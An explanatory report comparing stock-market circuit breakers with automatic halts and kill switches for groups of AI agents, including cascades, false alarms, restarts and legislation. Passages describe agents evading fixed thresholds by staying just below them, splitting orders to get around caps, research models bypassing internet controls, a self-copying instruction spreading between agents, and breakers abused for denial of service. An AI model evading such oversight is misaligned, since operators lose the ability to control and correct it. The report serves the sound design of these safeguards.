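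The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reports that US market data support its model. The model predicts that volatility and trading activity rise sharply near a halt, and that sudden falls become more likely than sudden rises.

The evidence against a magnet effect, in which prices move faster as they near a halt threshold, comes mostly from March 2020. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The Working Group also rejected the effect, because prices kept falling past the 7 per cent threshold and stopped short of the next one at 13 per cent. On 11 March, the index fell 6.07 per cent, short of the first threshold. But prices can speed up on the way to a threshold and then keep falling beyond it, so the day's lowest price is weak evidence. A better test is how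 fast traders sold in the minutes before a halt, but on three of the four days the market had been open for less than six minutes, and on 16 March for only one second.

#### Why the effect of a halt is hard to measure

The effect of a halt is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without it. Halts occur on the worst days, and extreme volatility usually subsides with time, so calmer trading afterwards doesn't prove that the halt helped. Heavy selling before a halt may be a response to the news that would have caused the halt anyway, rather than to the approaching halt. When a halt covers the whole market, no similar shares are trading normally for comparison.

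Jian and colleagues addressed part of this by examining an earlier period, before the halt rule existed, in which the Chinese index fell far enough that the rule would have triggered a halt. In that period, the index's distance from the future threshold had no significant effect on jumps. This supports a magnet effect, although investors' mood and the news may also have differed between the periods. In March 2020, central banks announced emergency measures between halts, so it is hard to separate the effects of the measures from those of the halts. The four halts also came from one crisis, so they provide less evidence than four unrelated crashes would.

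Regulators who choose a threshold by counting how often the market fell by 5 per cent before a halt existed may underestimate how often a halt at 5 per cent would trigger, because the halt itself changes trading. Chen and colleagues warn that this can lead regulators to set the threshold too close to normal prices.

### Spacing, coordination and reopening

The record gives the clearest support for setting thresholds far apart.

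| Episode | First threshold | Second threshold | Trading time from reopening to the second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | about 7.1% | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | about 6 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | about 1 minute |
| US, March 2020 | 7% | 13% | not reached |

These cases differ in the length of the second halt as well as the spacing of the thresholds. In 1997 and in China, reaching the second threshold closed the market for the day. In the US in 2020, it would have caused only another 15-minute halt, so traders had less to lose if the market reached it. A wide gap between thresholds and a short second halt both weaken the reason to sell early, and their effects can't be separated using the historical record.

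*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* argues that a halt triggered by volatility instead of a fixed price would reduce the magnet effect. This result is theoretical, and none of the market-wide halts described here used such a trigger.

Linked markets need compatible rules. In March 2020, E-mini futures reached their 5 per cent overnight limit before three of the four halts, so traders couldn't use them to judge how much further shares might fall when the stock market opened. CME later widened the limit to 7 per cent. It also agreed to reopen the main index futures five minutes before shares after a market-wide halt, which gives investors a recent price to guide their orders. In August 2015, a similar lack of current share prices made it hard to value funds.

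Reopening also needs safeguards. A price collar sets a range for the auction price, and some exchanges extend the auction if the price would fall outside it. According to the Working Group, funds with such collars were less likely to pause again after the halts of March 2020. Reopening auctions depend on a few firms. In most categories of securities, the five most active firms had a larger share of these auctions than of ordinary opening auctions, so reopening could be much harder if several of them stayed away.

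Participants improved with practice, and shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, although that halt also followed a gradual midday fall. Since the SEC made the US market-wide rules permanent in March 2022, the exchanges have had to take part in all industry-wide tests, analyse every market-wide halt, and report to the SEC with recommendations.

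## Automatic circuit breakers for groups of agents

Unlike a trading halt, a software circuit breaker reacts to failed calls. This works well when a tool breaks down, but a breaker for a group of agents has to measure something other than failed calls and is harder to reset.

### The three-state breaker

A software circuit breaker is always in one of three states:

1. Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. If they reach a threshold, such as five of the last ten calls, the breaker opens.
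2. Open: the breaker refuses every call immediately, without contacting the service. After a waiting time, such as 30 seconds, it becomes half-open.
3. Half-open: the breaker lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again for another 30 seconds.

As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means traffic can flow. Suppose the wholesaler's database returns an error to every call for ten minutes, and a shop's agent calls it once a second. Without a breaker, the agent makes 600 failed calls. With one, it makes five calls and then one trial call every 30 seconds, about 25 in total.

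*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that gives each of an agent's tools its own breaker and routes work around any tool whose breaker is open. A breaker stays open for a waiting period before it allows a trial call, which prevents repeated failures when a tool keeps switching between working and failing. After a successful trial call, traffic returns gradually over several more successful calls, so the tool isn't overwhelmed as soon as it recovers.

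This breaker is a poor fit for a misbehaving agent, because the agent's harmful calls may all succeed, as the orders in the restocking example do. Even if an employee opened the breaker by hand, the next trial order in the half-open state would succeed and the breaker would close again, because the trial checks only whether the service works, not whether the order is sensible.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, uses triggers tied more closely to an agent's own mistakes. Its breaker opens after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated refusals under the company's rules, or when a change doesn't improve the measurement that prompted it. It then hands the problem to a person. The check for improvement could work in the restocking example, where a rising price prompts orders that raise the price further. A breaker in the shop's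 host could stop the agent after an order or two, but only if the programmers had chosen the price as the measurement to check.

### Signals for groups of agents

Other signals depend on what several agents do together, and not everyone along the path of a request can observe them.

| Signal | Who can observe it | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages between two agents | Either agent's host, or a gateway between them | An agent goes back over a step |
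| Rate of spending | The host for its own agent, a bank for all its customers | A large seasonal order |
| Growth in transactions | The service that receives them, or a shared gateway | Shops open for the day |
| Similar actions by many agents | A wholesaler, marketplace or exchange that serves them all | Real news that justifies the same reaction |

Repetition alone is a weak signal, since agents often repeat steps in successful runs. For two agents stuck thanking each other, a better measure is the number of messages since the task's state last changed. A gateway can count these messages without judging their content.

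Growth in transactions comes closest to measuring a runaway dynamic directly. The wholesaler can estimate R by dividing the orders in one ten-second period by those in the previous period. The estimate is unreliable when there are few orders. If 10 orders come in one period and R is 1, the next period will bring 15 or more about 8 per cent of the time. A rise from 76 orders to 114 is the same ratio, but chance alone would almost never produce it.

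Similarity between agents' actions can reveal a shared reaction before the total volume of actions becomes large. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs, and showed only some agents a running count of earlier recommendations. The agents who saw the counts converged on extreme and unpredictable favourites that depended less and less on the songs' own appeal. Agents were generally far more prone to this than people, and their cascades were less able to self-correct. Prices, ratings and popularity counts could have a similar effect in a marketplace.

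### The restocking example with a breaker

Suppose the wholesaler sets a breaker to trip when the shops place 50 orders within one ten-second generation. With R at 1.5, the generations have 10, 15, 23, 34 and 51 orders, so the breaker trips after about 40 seconds. By then the shops have placed 132 orders.

If the breaker stops the agents by cutting off their models, and this takes the full 35 seconds of a switch like OpenAI's Control Room, the flow grows by a factor of about 4.1 before the agents stop. It reaches about 207 orders per generation, and the shops place about 490 orders in total, less than half the 1,133 they place if an employee gives the stop command after a minute. Halving the threshold to 25 would trip the breaker about 17 seconds earlier and halve the final flow to about 103.

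The wholesaler can do better by having its own order system refuse new orders. This takes effect almost at once, so the total stays at about 132, although the agents keep running and may keep sending orders. Where the breaker acts can therefore matter more than its threshold.

A breaker that measures only the flow is worse at catching slow cascades than fast ones. With R at 1.1, the flow takes almost three minutes to reach 50 orders per generation, and the shops have placed about 456 orders by then, more than three times as many as with R at 1.5. A second trigger based on the total number of orders would catch the slow cascade earlier.

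### False alarms

Harmless events can also cross a threshold. If the software at all 100 shops places a weekly order at nine o'clock on Monday, the wholesaler gets 100 orders in one generation and the breaker trips, even though the next generation would have been nearly empty. Requiring two high counts in a row would avoid this false alarm, but in a real cascade with R at 1.5, it would let through the next generation of 76 orders.

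False alarms are a bigger problem when real cascades are rare. Suppose a company runs a million workflows, and ten of them turn into cascades. A detector that catches 99 per cent of cascades and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other workflows would catch about ten cascades and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

| | Number | Halted |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway workflows | 10 | 9.9 |
| Ordinary workflows | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

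Only 9.9 of about 10,010 halts are justified, or roughly one in a thousand. If employees spend five minutes on each halt, they need more than 830 hours to find the roughly ten justified ones. Employees who learn that nearly every halt is a false alarm may also begin restarting agents without checking.

Catching the last 1 per cent of runaway cases would hardly change the share of justified halts, which depends mainly on the false alarm rate. That rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half the halts to be justified. A company could instead halt the agents only when two signals trip together. If each signal has the same error rates and their errors are independent, false alarms drop to about 100, and one halt in eleven is justified. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a busy sale day raises spending, transactions and similarity at the same time.

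A halt can be worthwhile even when the alarm is probably false. If one alarm in a thousand is correct, halting is worthwhile when a runaway would do more than about a thousand times as much harm as a false halt. A weak signal is enough to justify delaying a coffee order by 30 seconds, which does almost no harm, but shutting down the wholesaler for a day requires much stronger evidence.

### Staged responses

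A staged breaker starts with minor measures and stops everything only if they fail. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes one for controlled markets in which agents trade services. The paper discusses how human-level general abilities might arise from many specialised agents working together instead of from a single system.

The proposed breaker monitors risk indicators such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and how fast agents create new tools. Its first stage raises transaction costs or limits request rates only for particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market. Its last stage pauses all non-essential agent activity. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, because agents that can act almost for free may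 flood others with requests.

Reid and colleagues recommend similar stages for markets and shared resources. In markets, an operator would track how many agents switch sellers together across several marketplaces, then slow or pause them when their actions become too closely linked. For a shared resource, such as a quota of calls to a service or water in a reservoir, the trigger would be all agents' combined use. In open settings where no operator covers every agent, each company would limit its own agents' rate of actions, tool calls and total resource use. Reid and colleagues admit the right thresholds are hard to determine, and Tomašev and colleagues say many of their own measures still need to be developed in practice.

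Reid and colleagues also recommend a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, similar to the wholesaler's three-minute hold on orders. With even a 30-second hold, the flow would grow by a factor of 1.4 during a 35-second stop, instead of 4.1. The delay gives the later stages more time to work, but it doesn't reduce R, so the cascade continues.

A local first stage works best when a few agents cause most of the spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied a self-copying instruction in test populations of agents. Among the agents infected by the 30th time step, 43 per cent infected no others, while the most infectious fifth caused 62 per cent of further infections. Screening the output of the most widely read agents could therefore prevent much of the spread. Screening would work less well in the restocking example, where all hundred agents contribute about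 equally and the wholesaler would have to stop at least 34 of them to bring R below 1.

### Restarting the agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents resume full operation only after the anomaly that triggered the breaker has been classified and, if necessary, contained. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a halt preserve the agent's state and record the time and the condition that caused it. It treats the trigger as a policy for the organisation to set rather than a number for a programmer to choose. It also recommends that every tool with a reversible effect offer a compensating action, so that the breaker can undo a step without waiting for an employee.

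The half-open state needs to change too, because a small trial can make a dangerous group look safe. Suppose the wholesaler lets ten of the hundred agents return. R is proportional to the number of agents running, so it is only 0.15, and any wave of orders soon fades. If the wholesaler takes this as a success and readmits the other ninety, R goes back to 1.5.

A better trial would measure how much each agent adds to R. If the ten agents' first 100 orders prompt 15 more, R is 0.15, or 0.015 per agent. The wholesaler can readmit up to 66 agents before R reaches 1. This estimate is rough because chance alone could easily change the 15 orders to 11 or 19, which would put R for all hundred agents anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.9. The wholesaler should readmit the agents in small groups and repeat the measurement after each group.

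Restarts also need random delays, as retries do. If each of the hundred agents saved one order during the halt, sending them all at once would trip the breaker again. With random waits of up to ten minutes, fewer than two of these orders arrive per generation on average. The delays only prevent the initial rush, and if the agents still treat a rising price as a reason to buy, even two orders can start another cascade.

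Hysteresis, which here means using a lower threshold for restarting than for stopping, prevents rapid switching between the two. For example, the wholesaler could halt the shops at 50 orders per generation but return to normal only after the flow had stayed below 20 for five minutes. Wang and Saxena recommend hysteresis for trading agents.

### Breakers as targets

Anyone who can trip a breaker can use it for a denial-of-service attack, stopping other people's work. A rival who knows the wholesaler's threshold could place 50 small orders within ten seconds and halt all hundred shops. To make this harder, the wholesaler could count at most one order per shop in each generation. The rival would then need 50 accounts, while a real cascade would still trip the breaker because its orders come from many shops.

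This defence depends on knowing who owns each account. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. If a breaker counts agents instead of owners, one person could trip it by registering enough agents.

The software that checks requests can also be attacked. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway that uses a language model to check each tool call. If the checking software fails, the gateway refuses every agent's calls until the software recovers. In one configuration, the gateway can check only about 2.8 calls a second, in the order they arrive. If agents together send 10 calls a second, more than 400 are waiting after a minute, and a new call waits over two and a half minutes. An attacker could therefore block other agents without breaking any rule that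 the gateway checks.

Agents can also avoid a breaker by staying just below its threshold. If the shops' agents place 49 orders in every generation, they place 17,640 orders in an hour without tripping the breaker. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to adapt to fixed thresholds in this way and recommend triggers that change and stay hidden from the agents. Reid and colleagues also recommend hidden triggers for shared resources.

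Hidden triggers make deliberate attacks harder and should weaken the magnet effect, which depends on traders knowing a halt is near. But honest companies can't plan around hidden limits, and outsiders can't easily check whether the operator applies them fairly. A compromise is to publish the types of signal and the restart procedure while keeping the exact thresholds secret.

### Tests of halts on groups of agents

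At least two research groups tested automatic halts on groups of agents in 2026. Wang and Saxena added several controls to their simulated stock market. One is an automatic freeze that blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price falls within 60 seconds by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute changes. The freeze triggers without a language model's decision. A separate loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 per cent of a full position.

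The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's measured decisions. The large sale was 120,000 shares over ten minutes.

| Control | False report | Large sale | Crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange-style pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
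| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange-style pause copied the US price bands for large stocks. With 200 or 400 agents, it did not trigger in any of the 300 runs with a false report. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the bands fell along with the price. The freeze reacted within a minute and stopped the orders that had not yet reached the market.

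It also caused false alarms. In an hour without a shock, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each halt lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents could not trade for about 24 minutes of that hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced the halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With the higher threshold, the freeze and loss limit together still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents.

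A halt could also do harm by trapping investors in a stock that has really lost value. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the stock's true value by 8 per cent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price a further 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below the new value. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1 per cent of the new value. But the freeze did not help when agents followed the rule to sell automatically at a 3 per cent loss, because those sales bypassed it. The market then collapsed in all 150 runs of the 2010-style crash.

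Wang and Saxena's check with a live model did not test the halts. The simulation also gave the controls to every agent, but real traders or their brokers would have to install them.

Still, the freeze shows that separate breakers can act together if they all respond to the same price. In the restocking example, each shop's host could freeze orders when the price rises by more than 50 cents within a minute. At one cent per order, the freeze would start within 30 seconds, without anyone counting all the orders. If only half the shops had such a breaker, R among the rest would fall to 0.75, and they would place about 100 more orders before the cascade ended.

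*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested a more selective halt. Its software records which agents have read which outputs. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the software traces everything that depends on it and can then pause all the affected work or block only the actions that could cause harm. Zhan and colleagues compared both options with A2A's cancellation in 42 runs with faulty data.

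| Response to the alert | Runs with no harmful action afterwards | Median share of healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Airlock: pause all affected work | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: block only harmful actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent often failed because other agents had already read its output. Cancelling pending actions would have stopped at most one of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable when the alert came, because the agents had not yet issued the other 75.

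The agents in this comparison were fixed programs. Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 tests with language models that prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar. In the tests with a fault, the researchers planted a false booking. Without a halt, the agents switched lamps and posted announcements for it. With either version of Airlock, they took no such action after the alert. When the false booking affected the whole plan, the building's assistant could answer none of six user questions if all affected work was paused, but it answered five correctly with the more selective option.

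In most of these tests, the researchers supplied the alert themselves, so the results don't show how often false alarms would make Airlock halt healthy work. The method also needs every agent to run under the same recording software, which independent shops and wholesalers don't have. Even if they did, tracing wouldn't narrow down which agents were involved in the restocking cascade, because all hundred read the same price.

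Larger groups delayed the central record, which fell 52 to 91 seconds behind when Zhan and colleagues spread 63 agents over 63 sites. In the overloaded tests, harmful actions occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. In the restocking example with R at 1.5, a 91-second delay would let the flow of orders grow about fortyfold.

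## Where the comparison with markets fails

A trading halt depends on six conditions. Trouble shows up in one public number, the price. Every order passes through venues that follow the same halt. The venues know their members, who have legal duties. A short pause does little harm. Exchanges can cancel the worst trades afterwards, and people use the pause to reconsider. Groups of agents meet some of these conditions but seldom all six.

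The first three depend largely on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of common control. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept its rules. In open environments, agents interact over public infrastructure, and no central authority governs them all.

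| Condition | US share trading | One company's agents | A shared marketplace | The open internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared measure of trouble | Price | The company's own logs | The marketplace's counts | Only where there is a public price or rating |
| Path that every action takes | Exchanges under common halt rules | A gateway, if nothing bypasses it | The marketplace, for deals made there | None |
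| Known participants with duties | Brokers | The company itself | Members under contract | Often unknown |

### A measure, a venue and known members

A share price combines the effects of everyone's orders in one number. Few agent failures have a comparable number. Suppose a false bank account number for a coffee importer spreads among the agents of twenty companies. Each agent pays its usual invoice on the usual day, so the number and size of payments stay the same. Only someone who compares the account number with an independent record can find the error. The restocking example is unusually favourable because the wholesaler's price reflects every order. Even there, if the shops bought from five wholesalers, there would be five prices and no index to combine them.

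US halts bind every exchange, so a trader can't keep selling a halted share on another one. A marketplace for agents can halt only the orders placed through it. If it pauses coffee orders, a shop's agent may still be able to send the same order through the wholesaler's A2A address, a web browser or an email account. Trading can also move between linked financial markets, but regulators know those markets and can coordinate their rules. In NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that some AI systems run on computers outside US jurisdiction.

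A halt can spread beyond its target when the operator can't tell its users apart. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article on the legal site Lawfare. The block was temporary, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A stock exchange can act more narrowly because each order reaches it through a broker that has to identify its customers.

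Even when an agent's owner is known, rules must define what the owner is responsible for. When Knight Capital's router failed, US rules made Knight responsible for checking the orders it sent. If an agent places a ruinous order, responsibility could lie with the company that trained the model, the seller of the agent's software, the shop, or the wholesaler that accepted the order. A marketplace can assign responsibility by contract, but strangers' agents that meet on the open internet have no such contract.

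### Pauses that do harm

An investor who can't sell during a 15-minute trading halt still owns the same shares. The delay may be costly, especially for someone who needs cash, but it leaves nothing half done. An agent, however, may be in the middle of a job when it is halted. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's records to a new server and has copied 6,000 of 10,000 when the halt begins. If the tills now write to the new server while the accounts program still reads the old one, the two sets of records will differ more the longer the halt lasts.

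Other agents manage processes that continue when the agents are halted. Suppose an agent controls the cooling in a food warehouse that has to stay below 5°C. The temperature is 3°C and rises by 2°C an hour without the agent, so a 15-minute halt is harmless but a two-hour halt ruins the food. No single length of halt suits every agent, so owners would have to state in advance how long each job can wait and what takes over during a halt.

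A halt also does more damage the more kinds of work it stops. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a CSET article for policymakers, warns that broader interventions may cause more disruption, and contrasts cutting power to one chip with cutting it to a whole data centre. A market-wide halt stops one activity, share trading. If many companies use the same model for deliveries, customer service and software repair, shutting it down stops all of these at once, and perhaps also stops the agents that would help to fix the fault.

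### Actions that nobody can cancel

US share trades normally settle on the next business day, which gives exchanges time to cancel a mistaken trade before the shares and money change hands. Many agent actions take effect immediately. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending or completed, and whether anyone can still stop it.

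If a circuit breaker halts a shop's agent after it pays a supplier but before it records the payment, the shop's books still show an unpaid invoice, which a restarted agent may pay again. An exchange avoids such mismatches because it keeps a single record of each trade, which both sides must accept. The shop and the supplier keep separate records, and neither can correct the other's.

A marketplace could partly copy the exchange by holding each payment for an hour and releasing it only if no halt has begun. But sellers would wait longer for their money, and the hold wouldn't restore a deleted file or recall a sent email.

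### The same agents after the pause

During a trading halt, people can check the news, call each other or move cash. A language model's output depends on its input, so an agent that restarts with the same instructions and data is likely to continue as before. Language models usually pick words partly at random, which changes individual answers but not the average behaviour of a large group.

Suppose the coffee wholesaler halts orders after 40 seconds, when the shops have placed 132, and lets ordering resume five minutes later. If the price and the instructions are unchanged, R is still 1.5, and the next generation has 76 orders, the same as without the halt. The shops reach 3,872 orders after seven minutes instead of two, so the halt has only delayed the cascade.

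Agents that use the same search tool to look for new information during the pause may all find the same page. If a false report triggered the halt and is still online, rereading it won't help. A halt for agents should therefore last until someone has corrected the data, changed the instructions or told the agents why the halt occurred, whereas a trading halt can run on a fixed timer.

A pause can still help if something else in the system changes. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, US-style pauses made the fall smaller, even though the agents' decision probabilities stayed the same throughout.

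### Would agents act before a halt?

Agents that have information about a threshold might act before it takes effect, as traders do under the magnet effect. Suppose a shop pays 50 cents to store a case of coffee for an extra day and loses 10 dollars in sales for each case it lacks. Let q be the probability that a halt blocks tomorrow's order. Ordering today is cheaper if

q × 10 > 0.50,

which means a q above 5 per cent. Human shopkeepers would have different costs and make different guesses about q, so a rush would build up gradually. A hundred agents with the same model, instructions and data could pass the 5 per cent mark together. A day's orders would then arrive at once, and could trigger the halt.

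This is conjecture, because the existing evidence doesn't test it. Studies of human traders and older trading programs disagree about the magnet effect. Wang and Saxena gave their models prices, holdings and news but no halt threshold, so the simulated agents had no halt to anticipate. Tomašev and colleagues only forecast that advanced agents will adapt to fixed thresholds. A simple, direct test would be to give models the same market descriptions with and without a sentence about an approaching halt, and compare how often they sell.

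There is some evidence that agents can get around other kinds of limits. In July 2026, according to Gulf News, OpenAI's research models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models were running cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, which is very different from a shop's agent counting orders to stay under a cap.

Splitting an order takes much less planning than anticipating a halt. If the wholesaler refuses an order for 200 cases with the message "maximum 50 per order", a model may place four orders for 50. The wholesaler can prevent this by limiting each owner's total quantity over a period, if it can identify the owners. Splitting isn't always harmful. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the price fell less when agents split each sale into four orders, because this spread their sales over more time.

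### Controls that transfer better

Three other market controls suit agents better: checks before an order takes effect, limits on a total, and kill functions held by an intermediary. They need only a point that the action has to pass through, and don't depend on a public price or on what participants do during a pause.

Before the wholesaler's order system accepts an order, it can compare the quantity with the shop's usual purchases and look for duplicates. It can also cap the total quantity of coffee sold per hour, and that cap still works if a shop opens ten accounts.

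A kill function works best when its holder controls something the agent can't operate without, such as its model or its access to the order system. According to Gulf News, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recognised in guidance published in August that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the connection between agents and the machines running their models, not just stop the agents' own processes. However, a model supplier's switch covers only its own service, not copies of a model that other people run.

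Feldgoise and colleagues recommend matching the intervention to the incident. Whoever orders a stop needs to find out where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check the result. In the restocking example, the orders come from a hundred shops, but the least disruptive measure is for one wholesaler to stop accepting coffee orders. The wholesaler can check the result by counting new orders. Shutting down the shops' models would also end the cascade, but it would stop all their agents' other work.

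Companies can also make pauses automatic, as trading halts are. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, so the activity should stop even if nobody answers the page. Thirty minutes is too long for the restocking cascade, which would go through 180 generations in that time, but the same rule could apply with a ten-second limit.

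### Congestion control and load-shedding

The internet and power grids handle overload without a central venue like a stock exchange.

In October 1986, congestion on the early internet cut the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, California, from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers kept resending lost packets into a network that was already full. Engineers fixed this by changing the senders' software. In the classic form of congestion control, each computer limits how many packets it has in transit. It raises the limit by one packet per round trip as long as packets arrive, and halves it when one is lost.

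Suppose two computers have 60 and 20 packets in transit on a path that can carry 80. A packet is lost, and both halve their limits, to 30 and 10. Twenty round trips later they reach 50 and 30, which fills the path again, and they drop to 25 and 15. The gap between them each time the path fills shrinks from 40 packets to 20, then to 10. They approach equal shares although neither has any information about the other.

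Agents' software could do the same by halving its rate of requests after each refusal and raising it slowly afterwards. This doesn't require a marketplace or agent identities, but it works only if some requests are refused, and in the restocking example the wholesaler accepts every order. It also depends on cooperation, because a sender that never slows down gets more than its share. A shop competing for the last coffee therefore has a reason not to slow down.

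Power grids can cut customers off without their cooperation. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 50 or 60 cycles a second. Devices at substations measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers at fixed thresholds. The grid companies decide in advance which blocks go first and try to spare essential users. On 9 August 2019, after Britain lost two large power sources within moments of each other, the frequency fell to 48.8 cycles a second and the devices cut off about a million customers. They had power again within about 45 minutes, but the disruption to rail travel lasted much longer because some trains had shut themselves down and needed a visit from a technician before they could restart.

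Every device on the grid can detect trouble on its own by measuring the same frequency, but most agent networks have no such shared signal. In a market, the price can serve this purpose, which is why separate freezes worked together in Wang and Saxena's simulation. Ranking customers in advance can be applied more widely. A wholesaler could first refuse orders that only build up stock, then routine orders, and finally urgent orders for medicine or baby milk. It would have to rank orders by product and quantity rather than by the labels from the shops' agents, which might mark every order as urgent.

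### Building the missing venue

Some researchers accept that agents have no equivalent of an exchange and propose to build one. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies agent economies by whether people planned them and by how freely their transactions affect the human economy. It predicts that if current trends continue, an unplanned economy will emerge with few barriers between it and the human economy, and it discusses how to design a safer one.

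Tomašev and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, propose a controlled market separate from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check outputs such as payments, code and messages before they affected anything outside. They also propose safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation.

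Such a market would meet several of the missing conditions. Its operator could see every transaction, identify every member and hold back actions until they were safe to release. It could also measure more than prices. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for stable groups of agents that exchange large amounts of data, and for tasks that agents can complete together but not alone. They acknowledge that dangerous abilities may develop gradually, in which case the operator would have to follow trends as well as thresholds.

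The human checks would be the main practical obstacle. If one employee can check two orders a minute, the first ten orders of the restocking cascade take five minutes, and the cascade cannot grow faster than the employee can check orders. But on an ordinary morning, checking one order from each of the hundred shops would take 50 minutes, and shops use agents to avoid such work. If the operator checked only large or unusual orders, the small, normal ones that make up the cascade would go through unchecked.

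Companies would also need a reason to join a trading venue. Stock exchanges attract traders partly because buyers are most likely to find sellers where everyone else trades, and partly because of legal requirements. An agent can already reach a supplier directly for almost nothing. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if common standards make agents very cheap to connect, adoption could outpace the safety infrastructure they propose. They say their framework is for large future networks, not today's agents. A venue might still attract members by guaranteeing payment and settling disputes, as card networks do for shops.

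The proposal also relies on several layers of defence, which may fail together. If each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, and their failures are independent, all four will miss the same event only one time in 10,000. If all four depend on the same activity log and the log is wrong, the figure could be close to one in ten. Tomašev and colleagues' approach requires the layers' failures to be largely uncorrelated. This is harder to achieve in a single venue, because its operator supplies the data for every layer. The operator may also earn fees on each transaction, which gives it a reason to delay a halt.

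Marketplaces under federated governance are a more modest version of the idea. They can require identities and impose limits and halts on deals made through them without separating agents from the rest of the economy, but their halts don't apply to deals made elsewhere.

### Who may order a halt

In stock markets, the authority to halt trading is settled before a crisis, but the authority to shut down AI systems mostly isn't. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that it remains unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

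The most detailed US proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and to companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. Officials would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version.

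| | US market-wide halt | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fall of 7, 13 or 20 per cent in the S&P 500 | Officials determine that a covered incident has occurred |
| Decision | Automatic | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the intelligence director |
| Who has to stop | Everyone who trades US shares | The company named in the order |
| Who carries it out | Exchanges | The same company |
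| Length | 15 minutes or the rest of the day | No fixed length |

According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would not get its own switch. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

The definition of a covered incident fits a single system that resists control better than it fits a cascade. It includes interfering with a shutdown, hiding actions from monitors, and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. In the restocking cascade, each agent pursues the goal its owner gave it. The cascade would probably qualify only under the bill's remaining test, which covers unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or 100 million dollars of damage. By then a halt would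 be too late to prevent most of the harm. If the shops' agents ran on models from three companies, officials would also have to issue three orders.

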